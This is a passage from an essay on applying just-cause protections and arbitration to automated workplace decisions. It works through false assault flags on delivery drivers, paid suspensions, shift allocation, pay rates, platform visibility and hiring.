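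Most assault flags would probably be wrong, because assaults are rare. Suppose 10 of 100,000 drivers assault someone in a month, and the software catches 9 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would produce about 100 false flags, so only about 8% of the flagged drivers would have assaulted anyone. A person should therefore watch the clip within an hour or two and lift the suspension if it plainly shows something else.

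Many clips will be less conclusive. One might show the driver grabbing a customer's arm but leave out the previous minute, when the customer slipped on ice. The company should preserve the longer footage immediately, speak to both people within three days, and decide within 14 days, which is also Seattle's limit for investigating egregious misconduct.

The suspension should be paid. Daugherty would have let the employer withhold wages and repay them if the charge failed, which avoids paying people who did assault someone. But the employer controls how long the investigation takes, and a worker without wages may resign before it ends. Two weeks' pay for this driver is $2,000, a modest price for keeping her away from customers immediately, before deciding whether she is guilty. If the company then dismisses her, her pay stops and she can appeal in the usual way. If the arbitrator finds no assault,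 she gets back pay from the date of dismissal.

### Decisions that are not discipline

The process works because dismissal involves an accusation that someone can prove or disprove, but many automated decisions about work contain no accusation. The Washington Post contract in Espinosa's case is typical. The company needs "good and sufficient cause" to discharge an employee, but it keeps the right to decide work assignments, the size of the workforce and the qualifications for each job, subject to the rest of the contract.

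Some decisions about shifts are a form of discipline. If the reinstated driver gets fewer routes because the false flags still lower her ranking, the company is penalising her for conduct it failed to prove. An arbitrator could ask whether she would have received the routes if the software had never flagged her. If so, the company needs just cause for the cut, whatever it calls the decision. If she has fewer routes because people in her area are ordering fewer parcels, there is no alleged misconduct for a hearing to examine.

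This test is hard to apply when no one can see the decision. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes freelancers on marketplaces such as Taskrabbit and Upwork who stay available for months while invitations from clients stop coming. They receive no notice or disciplinary charge, and an appeal deadline would have no clear start date. To appeal, they would first need regular figures on how often the platform showed them to clients compared with similar workers.

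Shift allocation is easier to contest when the contract has a rule for it. Everett's bus drivers bid for some of their work, and if software skipped a driver, the driver could show that the city had broken the bidding rule. The union would normally have to prove the breach, because the employer bears the burden of proof only in discipline cases. If there is no rule, an arbitrator has nothing to enforce, and the union has to bargain for one.

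If software miscounts a driver's hours, the union can file a grievance under the wage clause, and the First Student agreement adds penalties for late or incorrect pay. But if the software sets a different rate for each trip, an arbitrator cannot use just cause to determine what the fair rate would have been. The union and the employer would have to settle that through bargaining, or through interest arbitration where it exists.

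The model fits hiring least well, because an applicant has no job to lose. Even a new hire often has little protection. Under the Washington Post contract, most employees with less than six months' service cannot grieve a dismissal. In the EU, before selection starts, platforms must tell applicants which automated systems they will use. If software rejects an applicant for lacking a licence they actually hold, the applicant should get a new decision, but the employer should not need just cause to hire somebody else.
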